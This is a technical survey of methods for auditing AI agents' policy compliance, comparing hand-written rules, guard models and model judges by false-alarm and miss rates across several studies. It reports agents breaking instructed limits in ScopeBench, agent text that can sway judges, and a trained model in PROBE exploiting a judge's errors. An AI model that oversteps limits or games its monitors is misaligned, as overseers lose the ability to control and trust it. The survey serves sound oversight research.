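Checks are rarely independent. Two checks that misread the same message will misfire together, and so will checks for two rules that lack the same exception. With 30 checks and p = 1%, the false-positive rate for runs could be anywhere from 1%, if all the checks misfired on the same runs, to 30%, if no two misfired on the same run. The formula's 26% is near the top of that range.

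Published data show some of this clustering. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-14B, as a guard that reads a policy and a proposed tool call and decides whether to intervene. On their main test set, the guard wrongly flagged 5.34% of compliant calls. Runs average 3.29 calls, so if false flags were independent, about 16.5% of compliant runs would have at least one. The actual figure was 12.5%. On a second test set, the formula predicts 25%, and the actual figure was 18%. The comparison is rough because the average number of calls also includes runs with violations, and because differences in run length also lower the actual figure.

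False alarms also cluster in particular kinds of run. The rule that wrongly blocks cabin upgrades for basic economy misfires only on upgrades, and 14 of its 15 refusals in the sample that Yu and colleagues reviewed came from a single task. If an airline ran a sale on upgrades, its false-alarm rate would rise even though the checks hadn't changed.

Comparing two sets of rules doesn't reveal a mistake that both contain, and the compiled and hand-written airline rules shared one. Yu and colleagues counted 234 violations with the hand-written rules in airline runs without the gate, but 10 of these were cabin changes that broke no other rule. Without those 10, the violation rate would have been 63.5% instead of 66.3%.

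### Confirming each flag in a second pass

An obvious remedy is to have a model look at every flag again. Shang and colleagues tried this on 114 recorded runs from VIOLA, a collection in which several agents work together. The runs contain 1,709 calls, about 15 each. The procedure has four steps:

1. The guard reads each call with its output and the policies for that agent. If it suspects a violation, it quotes the policy clause and the evidence.
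2. Ordinary code tests whether the quoted text really occurs in the material.
3. The same model reviews each suspected violation. It rejects the suspicion if the instruction was optional, the rule doesn't apply to that agent or situation, the record doesn't support the claim, or the evidence shows that the agent complied.
4. A run counts as violating if at least one suspicion survives.

Even so, the procedure flagged 12 of the 18 compliant runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere between about 40% and 85%. By the formula, 12 of 18 corresponds to a misfire on about 7% of calls, and Shang and colleagues give the formula as part of the explanation. The published figures don't include a test without the third step, so we can't tell how many false alarms it removed. A model that misread a clause the first time may well misread it again, which is a good reason to use a different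 model or a person for the second pass.

Precision alone makes these results look much better, because 84% of the VIOLA runs contain a violation. The guard caught 78 of the 96 runs with a violation, and 78 of its 90 flags (87%) were correct. If it had the same detection and false-alarm rates at a company where 10% of runs contain a violation, only about 12% of its flags would be correct. A precision figure is therefore of little use unless the share of test runs with a violation is also given.

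Raising the threshold for a flag also reduces false alarms, but it misses more violations. The guard can return "verify" as well as "block". On the main test set, when both counted as flags, 12.5% of compliant runs were wrongly flagged and a violating call got through in 3.0% of the others. When only "block" counted, the figures were 7.5% and 8.2%. An auditor can use both answers by reading the "block" cases first and a sample of the "verify" cases later.

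### Pairs of faulty and clean runs

To measure false alarms, researchers need runs known to be clean. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) started with recorded runs in which Claude Opus 4.8 worked as a personal assistant. They inserted a fault into one copy of each run and kept the other copy as a clean control. This gave them 637 pairs, 49 for each of 13 kinds of fault.

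In one kind of pair, the researchers deleted a successful tool call and its result from the faulty copy, and the verifier had to determine whether the call had happened. In another, they added a sentence to the agent's final message falsely claiming it had done something. They added a true sentence to the control so that the verifier couldn't succeed just by flagging any added sentence.

A control is useful only if it is really clean. The researchers therefore rejected a pair if a second call with the same tool and arguments could have satisfied the requirement. They also examined each tool result for signs of failure, even when its status reported success. Their own verifier, SAURON, did far better than the other model judges, although all of them used GPT-5.6 Sol:

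| Verifier | Reads the full run | Faults detected | Clean controls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAURON | yes | 97% | 2% |
| Gandalf, with the run added | yes | 74% | 7% |
| Autorubric, with the run added | yes | 84% | 13% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | yes | 78% | 42% |
| Gandalf | no | 52% | 43% |
| Archipelago | no | 58% | 50% |
| Autorubric | no | 51% | 68% |

SAURON reads the run and the final data through small queries, such as a search for one tool's calls. It has to attach a source to every claim it uses. Code then compares exact values with the source, and a separate model call checks claims that need interpretation, using only the claim and the cited passage. SAURON can't base a verdict on a claim that fails either check. It saves the claims and sources behind each verdict in a "receipt".

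The 2% false-alarm rate applies to one requirement at a time. In a larger test by the same researchers, each run has 26 requirements on average. If each requirement had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, SAURON would flag 41% of clean runs. The screening also made the controls clearer than ordinary runs, so the rate in real use is probably higher than 2%.

### Replaying rules over successful runs

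A company with recorded runs can test its static rules before relying on them. Yu and colleagues take runs that passed the benchmark without the gate and count, for each pair of rule and tool, how many of the agent's calls to that tool the rule would have refused. They treat a pair as suspect if the rule would have refused at least 90% of those calls. The test needs no model and no newly written cases.

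The telecom rule that reversed the policy on payment requests stood out immediately because it refused 47 of the 49 payment requests (95.9%) in the passing runs. More than half of those runs contained such a request, so enforcing the rule would have disrupted many of them. The same rule also checked calls to the tool that reactivates a phone line, where it was correct and refused none of the 44 calls. Deleting the whole rule would have removed that check too, so the repair should change only how the rule handles payment requests.

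None of the airline or retail rules reached 90%, not even the faulty one about basic economy. Together, the airline rules blocked 31 of the 43 calls to the flight-update tool, or 72%. The replay test can find a rule that is almost always wrong, but it will often miss one that only lacks an exception.

A rule that refuses many calls in passing runs may still be correct. The airline rules refused 5 of 6 bookings in passing runs, mainly because the agent had treated a single yes as confirmation of several changes. Final-state grading can't detect a missing confirmation, so a run can pass even if it contains the violation the rule is meant to catch. A rule can't be assessed this way if the agent never used the relevant tool in a passing run, as happened with the tool that issues certificates.

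In AgentRx's optional pruning stage, a model decides which checks to remove. If it removes a good check, its flags are lost too. An auditor using this stage should keep the removed checks and read some of the flags they would have raised. Barke and colleagues leave it to future work to find the smallest set of signals that separates real failures from noise.

### What the reviewer needs to see

A reviewer has to read the flags that remain after these filters. She needs the whole policy, because an exception may be in a different section from the rule. She also needs every step of the run up to the flagged one, including all tool results, and the time of the call. The check's hint and evidence save time, but they can also influence her. For example, she may search less carefully for a confirmation after reading "no confirmation found".

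Shang and colleagues avoided this influence when they checked their benchmark's labels. Their reviewer saw the policies, the requests, the calls and the facts visible to the agent, but not the existing labels or any model's opinion. The reviewer read every call in a run before giving one verdict, and could answer "undecidable". The verdicts matched the existing labels for 98 of 100 runs. In the other two, the label recorded a violation and the reviewer found none.

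An auditor should expect less than 98% agreement on real flags, because the hard cases were removed from this benchmark before the review began. Every run had to be one that code could give a definite verdict on, and a person had already discarded cases with doubtful labels.

Barke and colleagues give a better idea of the work involved, though their annotators looked for the causes of failures as well as policy violations. They recorded a step and a reason for every failure before choosing the critical one. Annotating a Flash or RelWork run took 22 minutes and a Magentic-One run 24, slightly longer than a τ-bench run. The 170 runs took 62.5 hours, counting each run once. A typical Flash run has only three steps, each containing about eight smaller ones, so length alone doesn't explain the effort.

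Three people independently annotated 30 of the runs, and their average kappa was 0.89, which is very good agreement. But they knew that every run contained a failure, while a reviewer of flags also has to decide whether anything went wrong.

### Verdicts and repairs

That decision is harder. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) examined repairs to insecure code by seven agent programs, all using the older model GPT-4o-mini. Automatic checks of 1,030 runs found 252 candidate repairs that passed the functional tests but seemed to leave or create a security weakness. One author read all 252 and excluded 82, almost a third. Some had the dangerous code only in a test that nobody would deploy, and others had a safeguard elsewhere that made it harmless.

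The reviewer could choose among three verdicts: true positive, partial and false positive. "Partial" was for repairs with a visible defence that an attacker could still get around. Of the 170 confirmed cases, 39 were partial. The checks had a precision of 67% if partial cases count as correct flags and 52% if they don't.

A second author independently judged 35 of the cases. The two reviewers agreed on 28, with a kappa of 0.63. In five of the seven disagreements, one saw a false positive and the other saw a real weakness. The false positive rate therefore depends partly on who reviews the cases, and a single reviewer's count should have a margin of error.

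Bai and colleagues fixed the permitted verdicts in a codebook. They discussed borderline cases after each of three rounds and revised earlier verdicts when a new case changed a definition. An auditor also has to revise earlier verdicts if, for example, the airline decides halfway through the review that one yes can cover several changes.

For a customer-service audit, three verdicts are too few, because they don't indicate who has to act on the result. A more useful list would be:

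| Verdict | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | The agent cancelled an order without asking. | Count it against the agent. |
| Partial violation | The customer agreed to a return, but the agent never said which card would get the refund. | Count it separately. |
| False alarm | The check mistook an order number for a number of T-shirts. | Repair the check. |
| Unclear policy | The agent made two changes after one yes. | Ask whoever owns the policy. |
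| Faulty tool | The tool reported a cancellation that never happened. | Report it to the tool's maintainer. |
| Undecidable | A tool result is missing from the log. | Repair the logging. |

False alarms cluster, so it makes sense to sort the flags by rule and tool and read a few from each group before reading any group in full. If the first five flags in a group are false alarms with the same cause, the reviewer can stop and have the check repaired. The programmer should then run the repaired check on all the stored runs and compare its flags with the old ones, because a repair that removes 40 false alarms may also remove a correct flag. The runs that prompted the repair can serve as test cases for later versions, but measuring the new error rate fairly requires runs that nobody used for the repair.

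### Runs that no check flagged

Reading flags can reveal false alarms, but not missed violations. In the example with 1,000 runs and a false-positive rate of 26%, the checks leave 686 runs unflagged, and 20 of these contain a violation. A reviewer who read 100 of the 686 at random would find about three violations, each representing roughly seven among all the unflagged runs. Finding none would be reassuring, but up to about 3% of the unflagged runs could still contain a violation.

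Yu and colleagues included unflagged calls when they audited their hand-written rules. From each of the two domains, they drew 30 write calls that the rules had flagged and 50 that they had passed, 160 in total. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged each call from the conversation and the policy clauses, without seeing the rules or their verdicts. It gave a verdict on 159 calls and disagreed with the rules on 77, which is no better than chance. The researchers went through the 77 disagreements and recomputed the disputed facts from the tool results:

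| Cause of the disagreement | Calls |
|---|---|
| The judge got a fact wrong. | 30 |
| The judge accepted one yes for several changes. | 24 |
| The judge required the agent to list the details before the yes. | 19 |
| The rules missed a violation. | 3 |
| Unresolved | 1 |

All three missed violations were in retail and involved the same two clauses on refunds and exchanges, which the compiled rules did not cover. After the researchers added a hand-written rule for each clause, the measured violation rate for retail rose from 27.7% to 30.8% without the gate, and from 3.3% to 6.9% with it. Reviewing a sample of 50 unflagged calls had therefore revealed two missing rules that accounted for about half of the retail violations remaining with the gate.

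The researchers investigated only the calls on which the judge and the rules disagreed, so they would have missed any mistake the two shared. The rules also don't test whether the agent listed the details of an action, since code can't easily recognise such a list. Some of the 19 calls in the third row may therefore be real violations.

### Can a model judge do the reviewing?

SAURON provides the best evidence that automated verdicts can closely match human labels. Sanayei and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels for 2,586 requirements in 100 runs. Two people had labelled each requirement independently and agreed on 95% of them, and a senior annotator had settled the rest. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SAURON differed from the final labels on 65 requirements, or 2.5%. It cost about $3 per run, less than 20 minutes of a reviewer's time in most countries.

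The researchers read all 65 cases. In 48, SAURON had interpreted the requirement more strictly than the annotators, for example by failing a run because of one subclause. In 62 of the 65, the dispute was about what the requirement meant, not what had happened in the run. A strict judge produces extra false alarms, but a person can settle these quickly if the facts are clear.

In the audit by Yu and colleagues, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made mistakes that code with the right dates would avoid. It treated four 23-hour-old bookings as too old for the airline's 24-hour rule. It also flagged seven cabin changes because the agent hadn't checked whether the customer had already flown part of the trip, although every flight was still in the future.

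Sonnet 4.5 is older than GPT-5.6 Sol, which may account for part of the difference. The judge's design also matters. In the test with clean controls, false-alarm rates ranged from 2% to 68% even though every verifier used GPT-5.6 Sol. SAURON's F1 score fell by 0.03 when Sanayei and colleagues switched off the step that compares its claims with their sources.

Shang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model from the same family, to label their training data. Code returned a verdict on 3,036 of those records, and Sonnet 5's labels differed from it on 191. In 180 of these, the code reported a violation and Sonnet 5 didn't. The researchers haven't settled all of these cases, so the code may be wrong in some. If the code was always right, Sonnet 5 missed 16% of the violations.

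Bai and colleagues found a similar leniency inside teams of agents, where one model often reviews another's work. In at least 87 of the 115 confirmed failures from such teams, a reviewing model had let the weakness through. These figures don't give the reviewers' overall success rate, because the confirmed failures would exclude any weakness they caught. And GPT-4o-mini is a weak reviewer by late-2026 standards.

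The evidence supports using a model judge to sort flags, provided the judge has to cite the passage behind each verdict and code handles the dates and sums. It doesn't yet support letting the judge close cases alone. The company still has to settle disputes about what the policy means. A person also needs to sample the flags the judge dismisses regularly, because these usually don't get a second look, as upheld flags do. Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that text an agent writes to sway the judge can still mislead it, and they haven't tested SAURON against agents trained to write such text.

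## What the checks add and what they miss

Flags can also help a model judge find out why a run failed. Barke and colleagues measured how much they add by running AgentRx's judge with and without the log of flags. The judge had to find the critical step, where the run went irrecoverably wrong, and name the kind of failure.

### Flags as evidence for a judge

The comparison covers 170 failed runs, with three repetitions of each test. These are the results with GPT-5 and checks written step by step:

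| Runs | Number | Critical step found: run only | Critical step found: with flags | Kind of failure named: run only | Kind of failure named: with flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (retail) | 39 | 29.9% | 42.7% | 30.8% | 43.6% |
| RelWork | 45 | 51.9% | 61.5% | 46.7% | 55.6% |
| Flash | 42 | 80.2% | 81.7% | 58.7% | 59.5% |
| Magentic-One | 44 | 32.6% | 34.1% | 35.6% | 41.7% |

With the flags, the judge found the critical step 15 more times in 117 attempts on τ-bench and 13 more times in 135 on RelWork. On Flash and Magentic-One, it found the step only two more times each, which could be chance. Flash left little room for improvement because a typical run has three steps and the judge found the right one four times out of five without the flags. On Magentic-One, the flags reduced the judge's average error from 22.5 steps to 14.9.

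The paper's headline improvement of 75% compares AgentRx with an older method rather than a judge without flags. That method found the critical step in only 18.8% of cases on τ-bench, so a judge with no flags would also have beaten the older method there. Barke and colleagues appear to have used the best version of AgentRx for each set of runs. Their figure for Flash, 82.5%, matches the score of a judge that had a checklist of questions about each kind of failure but no flags.

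Other models benefited less consistently. With o3, flags alone lowered the τ-bench figure from 29.1% to 27.4%, a difference of two judgements, while flags and the checklist together raised it to 34.2%. On RelWork, flags clearly reduced o3's accuracy in naming the kind of failure, from 52.6% to 44.4%. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on the same measure rose from 21.4% to 28.2% on τ-bench and from 35.7% to 41.3% on Flash, but fell by about one point on the other two sets.

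### Which failures the flags help to identify

For τ-bench, Barke and colleagues break the results down by the kind of failure. Here GPT-5 had the checklist in both settings:

| Kind of failure | Runs | Named correctly without flags | Named correctly with flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misread a tool result | 8 | 66.7% | 100% |
| The agent's plan didn't fit the request | 6 | 5.6% | 61.1% |
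| A system failed | 1 | 0% | 66.7% |
| The agent broke an instruction or left its plan | 8 | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| The task left out necessary information | 13 | 0% | 0% |
| No tool could do what the customer asked | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| The agent invented information | 1 | 0% | 0% |

The checks help the judge with misread tool results because a check like the one for T-shirts gives it both numbers. They help most with plans that didn't fit the request, raising the judge's correct answers from 1 to 11 out of 18. Without flags, the judge tended to blame these failures on a broken instruction.

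The checks didn't help at all with the largest group, the 13 of the 39 runs in which the task left out something the agent needed. One customer wanted a black lamp, for example, but his instructions didn't specify which of several. A check on the agent's conduct has little to flag in such a run, because the main fault is in the task.

All 170 runs failed, so these results can't show how often the checks would flag a run in which nothing went wrong. The judge's task also assumes that there is a critical mistake to find. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) introduces a test with 1,423 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. Of these, 538 are correct, so the test can also measure how often a method reports a mistake that isn't there.

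A language model can also raise flags, instead of code. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentScope, which defines a condition for each of ten kinds of failure and has a language model test them. With GPT-5.1, AgentScope found the right step in 31.4% of 303 runs with planted failures, compared with 3.3% for a judge that read each run all at once. But the planted failures were of the same ten kinds that the conditions describe. On 126 runs from an independent collection, AgentScope and a judge that read step by step both scored 25.4%.

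### AgentPex: written rules, judged by a model

AgentPex, the tool with which Sharma and colleagues found broken rules in 83% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's perfect-scoring runs, also leaves the checking to a model. It works in three stages:

1. A program converts the run to a common format.
2. A model extracts rules from the agent's instructions and tool descriptions. They cover what the agent may write, the order of its actions, forbidden sequences of calls, and permitted arguments. The model also predicts a plan and a final state for the task.
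3. Separate judges compare the run with each set of rules and give it a score from 0 to 100.

For the airline, the extraction produced 68 rules about the agent's messages and 36 about the order of its actions. AgentPex then combines the judges' scores:

total = min(lowest critical score, weighted average of all scores)

The judges of the agent's messages and plan are always treated as critical, so good results elsewhere can't offset a serious fault. If the messages score 85 and everything else scores 100, the total is 85.

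Sharma and colleagues selected 450 τ²-bench runs by three models and dropped 26 because a judge's answer was incomplete. GPT-5 mini did all the extraction and judging for the remaining 424. The average totals were close, at 57.6 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 62.6 for GPT-4.1 and 62.9 for o4-mini, but the models differed more on individual rules. Claude wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message 449 times, GPT-4.1 did so 29 times, and o4-mini never did. But only o4-mini changed accounts without verifying the customer's identity. A company choosing between these models would learn more from the list of violations than from the totals.

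The scores are a poor guide to whether a run succeeded. On the rules about messages, failed runs averaged 56.9 and successful runs 70.2, but the two groups' scores overlapped a lot. A threshold of 65 caught only 48% of the failed runs. This is expected because an agent can follow every rule about its messages and still leave the database in the wrong state.

Annotators checked only 15 verdicts from the telecom domain, 13 of them flags, and found no false positives. With so few flags checked, up to about 20% of the tool's flags could still be wrong. The annotators also saw the tool's verdict and score before deciding, which may have influenced them. For the extraction, nine of ten sampled rules fully matched the instructions, and the tenth had lost a condition, the same kind of error as the missing exception for basic economy cabin changes.

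AgentPex can also count one mistake twice. The policy sentence that forbids writing text and calling a tool in the same message concerns both the agent's messages and the order of its actions. If the model extracts it under both headings, two judges deduct points for the same event. A single invented tool argument can also break an argument rule, depart from the predicted plan and lead to the wrong final state. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this lowers the total scores and propose merging overlapping rules before scoring. When counting violations, it is simpler to group flags that cite the same step and the same policy sentence.

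### Violations that a narrow check misses

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a simple mechanical check can miss. It has 30 security-testing tasks that ask an agent to find a secret code on a test website. The agent can reach the code only by breaking limits set in the instructions. In one task, the code is in a helpdesk ticket that the agent isn't allowed to read. An internal web address lets the agent assign the ticket to itself, but the instructions forbid changing a ticket's owner.

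If the agent submits the code, it must have broken a limit, and a short script can confirm this by comparing two strings. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4-mini, produced 1,440 runs under such limits. The script found violations in 227 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 then judged the other 1,213 and flagged 331.

An expert reviewed 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs without seeing the judge's verdicts, and found violations in 36 of the flagged runs and none of the unflagged ones. At that rate, about 240 of the 331 flagged runs contain a violation, still more than the script found.

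In 46 of the 331 runs, the secret code appeared in a tool result but the agent never submitted it. A script that also searched the tool results would have caught these runs. In the other 285 runs, the agent never obtained the code, for example because the server blocked the forbidden request.

Caldwell and colleagues treat the 46 as the most that executable checks could have added, but they considered only searches for the secret code. In the helpdesk task, a static rule could flag any call to the address that reassigns tickets, whether or not the call succeeded. They object, fairly, that writing such rules takes effort because somebody would have to list every forbidden server, alias, redirect and account for each task. But they didn't measure how many of the 285 runs the rules would catch. Their result shows that checking only the outcome misses a lot, which is also the weakness of final-state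 grading, but it is much weaker evidence about checks that read every call.

### Violations that depend on missing facts

Some violations leave no evidence in the run. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder contains a "Team Reference Sheet", which is actually a staffing plan that only the personnel department and managers may see. Neither the file's name nor the tool results reveal the restriction, so a program or person with only the run could not find the violation. The insurance promises studied at Carnegie Mellon similarly missed many violations because the records lacked the facts needed to decide.

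Wu and Gong's test, PhantomPolicy, has 60 cases in which the requested action breaks a policy and 60 similar cases in which it doesn't. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, attempted every case once, for a total of 600 runs. Reviewers read every run and changed 32 labels because the task alone didn't show whether the agent had broken a policy. In 14 of these runs, the agent avoided the violation that the case was meant to provoke, and in the other 18 it broke a policy in a supposedly safe case.

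The final count was 304 runs with a violation. Wu and Gong then compared a program that searches the visible text for sensitive terms with Sentinel, a system that has the missing facts:

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Search of the visible text | 40.1% | 96.1% |
| Sentinel | 87.8% | 98.2% |

Sentinel represents people, documents and projects in a graph, with facts such as who works in which department and who may see which file. When the agent tries to share a file, Sentinel adds that transfer to a temporary copy of the graph and checks the copy against seven rules. One rule is that a document restricted to the personnel department can't go to anyone without a suitable role. The whole test takes less than a millisecond.

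Across 599 runs, Sentinel raised 5 false alarms and missed 37 violations. In 10 of the misses, it advised asking the user for clarification, which Wu and Gong don't count as a flag. Most of the other misses occurred in situations the rules didn't cover.

These conditions were favourable because Sentinel had every relevant fact and the same researchers wrote the cases and the rules. In a separate test on the designed violations, they removed people and documents from the graph at random. Average recall fell from 100% with all the people and documents present to 52% with half and 20% with none, still without false alarms. An incomplete database could make an agent appear to follow the policy more closely than it does. An auditor would also need the facts as they stood at the time of the run, since a contact who has since left the company may have been a permitted recipient when the agent ran.

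### Rules that nobody wrote down

Caldwell and colleagues point out that people expect a coding agent not to delete the production database, even if nobody has told it not to. A static rule can't cover this expectation if neither the policy nor the tool descriptions mention it. AgentPex has the same gap by design, because its extraction instructions forbid the model from adding good practices that the text doesn't state.

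A model that writes dynamic checks can use common sense to cover some of the requirements a policy leaves unwritten. Near-miss detection also covers one kind of implied requirement, the look-ups an agent needs to apply a written rule. But a flag based on an unwritten rule is weaker evidence against the agent, as when AgentPex flagged the airline agent for not fetching the reservations again after cancelling them. If a company wants to hold its agent to such a requirement, it should add the requirement to the policy so that the agent can read it too.

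### Repeatable verdicts and correct verdicts

Code gives the same verdict every time it checks the same run, but a model judge's verdict can change. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 general chat prompts, then repeated the test with identical settings. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. Similarly, an average violation rate could stay stable while the set of runs flagged as violations changed. Sharma and colleagues didn't repeat their judgements, so the stability of AgentPex's verdicts is unknown.

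A judge can also be consistently wrong. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports 2,160 agent runs on τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks. The judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of the runs. But among 120 runs that people had labelled, 11 contained a write call that the policy forbade, and the judge passed at least 10 of those 11. A stronger judge passed 6. When given the policy document, the stronger judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct runs.

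Im's code check caught all 11 by comparing whether the task required a write call with whether the agent made one. Comparing the check with the judges is unfair to the judges, because the check used the benchmark's answer key to determine whether a write call was required. A company has no answer key for its own customers' requests and would need a static rule to decide whether a write call was allowed. The check is also very crude, since it passes a run in which the task calls for a cancellation and the agent cancels the wrong order.

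Agreement between code and a judge can be misleading too. *AgentLTL* (2026) compares a code measure of whether an answer is grounded in the tool results with the verdicts of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 runs, which sounds respectable. But the code accepted only 20.9% of the answers and the judge only 6.4%, so they would often agree by chance:

0.209 × 0.064 + 0.791 × 0.936 ≈ 0.754

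Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only (0.776 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754), or about 0.09. The percentages imply that about three in five of the answers the judge accepted had failed the code measure. This contradicts the paper's suggestion that the judge accepts an answer only if it passes the code measure and meets further conditions.

A judge's errors become more serious when another model can learn to exploit them. *PROBE* (2026) trains a model to provoke policy violations in an agent. It compares a judge's verdicts on four of the rules with those of two of the paper's authors. The judge caught 90% of the violations, but only 24% of its flags were correct. During one training run, the number of times it flagged the agent for changing data without confirmation rose from 133 to 302, and a code check confirmed none of these flags. The model seems to have learned to produce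 conversations that the judge would wrongly flag.

### What each method catches

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, compared code and judges on the same 400 customer-support runs. A script produced 100 clean runs, and a program planted one fault in each of the other 300. Eight hand-written rules and a small model, Qwen2.5 14B, then looked for the faults:

| Planted fault | Caught by the rules | Caught by a judge told to check every step |
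|---|---|---|
| Refund without the eligibility check | 100% | 100% |
| Refund of an unauthorised amount | 100% | 100% |
| Policy look-up for an invented product number | 100% | 100% |
| Order fetched again in place of the policy | 0% | 100% |
| Run stopped too early | 100% | 96% |
| Invented promise in the reply | 0% | 18% |

Neither method flagged any of the clean runs. The judge did better overall, and adding the rules would have caught only two more faulty runs. But the judge's results depended heavily on the model and the instructions. An 8B model with the same prompt flagged every clean run. When the 14B model was given only the request and the final reply, it flagged 33% of the clean runs. With that limited input, it also flagged runs whose faults left the reply unchanged no more often than their clean originals.

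The rules scored zero on two faults because none of them covered the order of the look-ups or the text of the reply. Mohammadi later wrote a rule for the required order. It caught all 50 faults of that type and flagged none of the clean runs, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the original rules had passed. The clean runs all followed the same script, so they didn't show how often a working agent takes the steps in another order. Invented promises are harder to check with a rule. The judge also did poorly on them, catching one of the four invented sentences every time but almost always missing the other three.

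### Cost and evidence

Code is cheap to run, but the total cost of checks depends on how often someone has to write new ones. Once written, a static rule costs almost nothing to apply to another run. AgentRx spends about 81% of its 18 cents per run on generating checks, so a judge alone is cheaper than dynamic checks. AgentPex costs about 2 cents and takes 139 seconds per run with GPT-5 mini, while the ScopeBench judge costs 23 cents. AgentScope took 25 seconds for a run of 4 steps, and about 750 seconds and 242 model calls for a run of 120 steps.

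Static rules have the largest speed advantage over a judge when the policy changes. A new static rule can check years of stored runs in minutes, whereas a judge has to read them all again. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) proposes a compromise in which a model summarises each run once in a short ledger, and a judge checks the ledger against later rules. On all eight sets of rules tested, a 12B model was at least as accurate reading ledgers as reading full runs. But the ledger has to keep every detail that a future rule might need, such as recipients and amounts, and nobody knows in advance what those rules will be.

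Code also gives better evidence, because a reviewer can see the values it compared and run it again. A judge's explanation is harder to test, but it can still identify the right call. The ScopeBench judge had to cite the call that broke a limit and the sentence that forbade it. In an earlier set of 100 runs, a majority of the five annotators found a violation in 74. In 70 of those, the judge cited at least one call that three or more annotators had marked.

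When code rejects a run that a judge accepts, Gupta recommends investigating rather than letting the judge overrule the code. That is sensible, given how many forbidden write calls Im's judges passed. Likewise, if the judge objects to a promise in the agent's reply and no rule covers promises, a clean result from the code is no reason to dismiss the objection.
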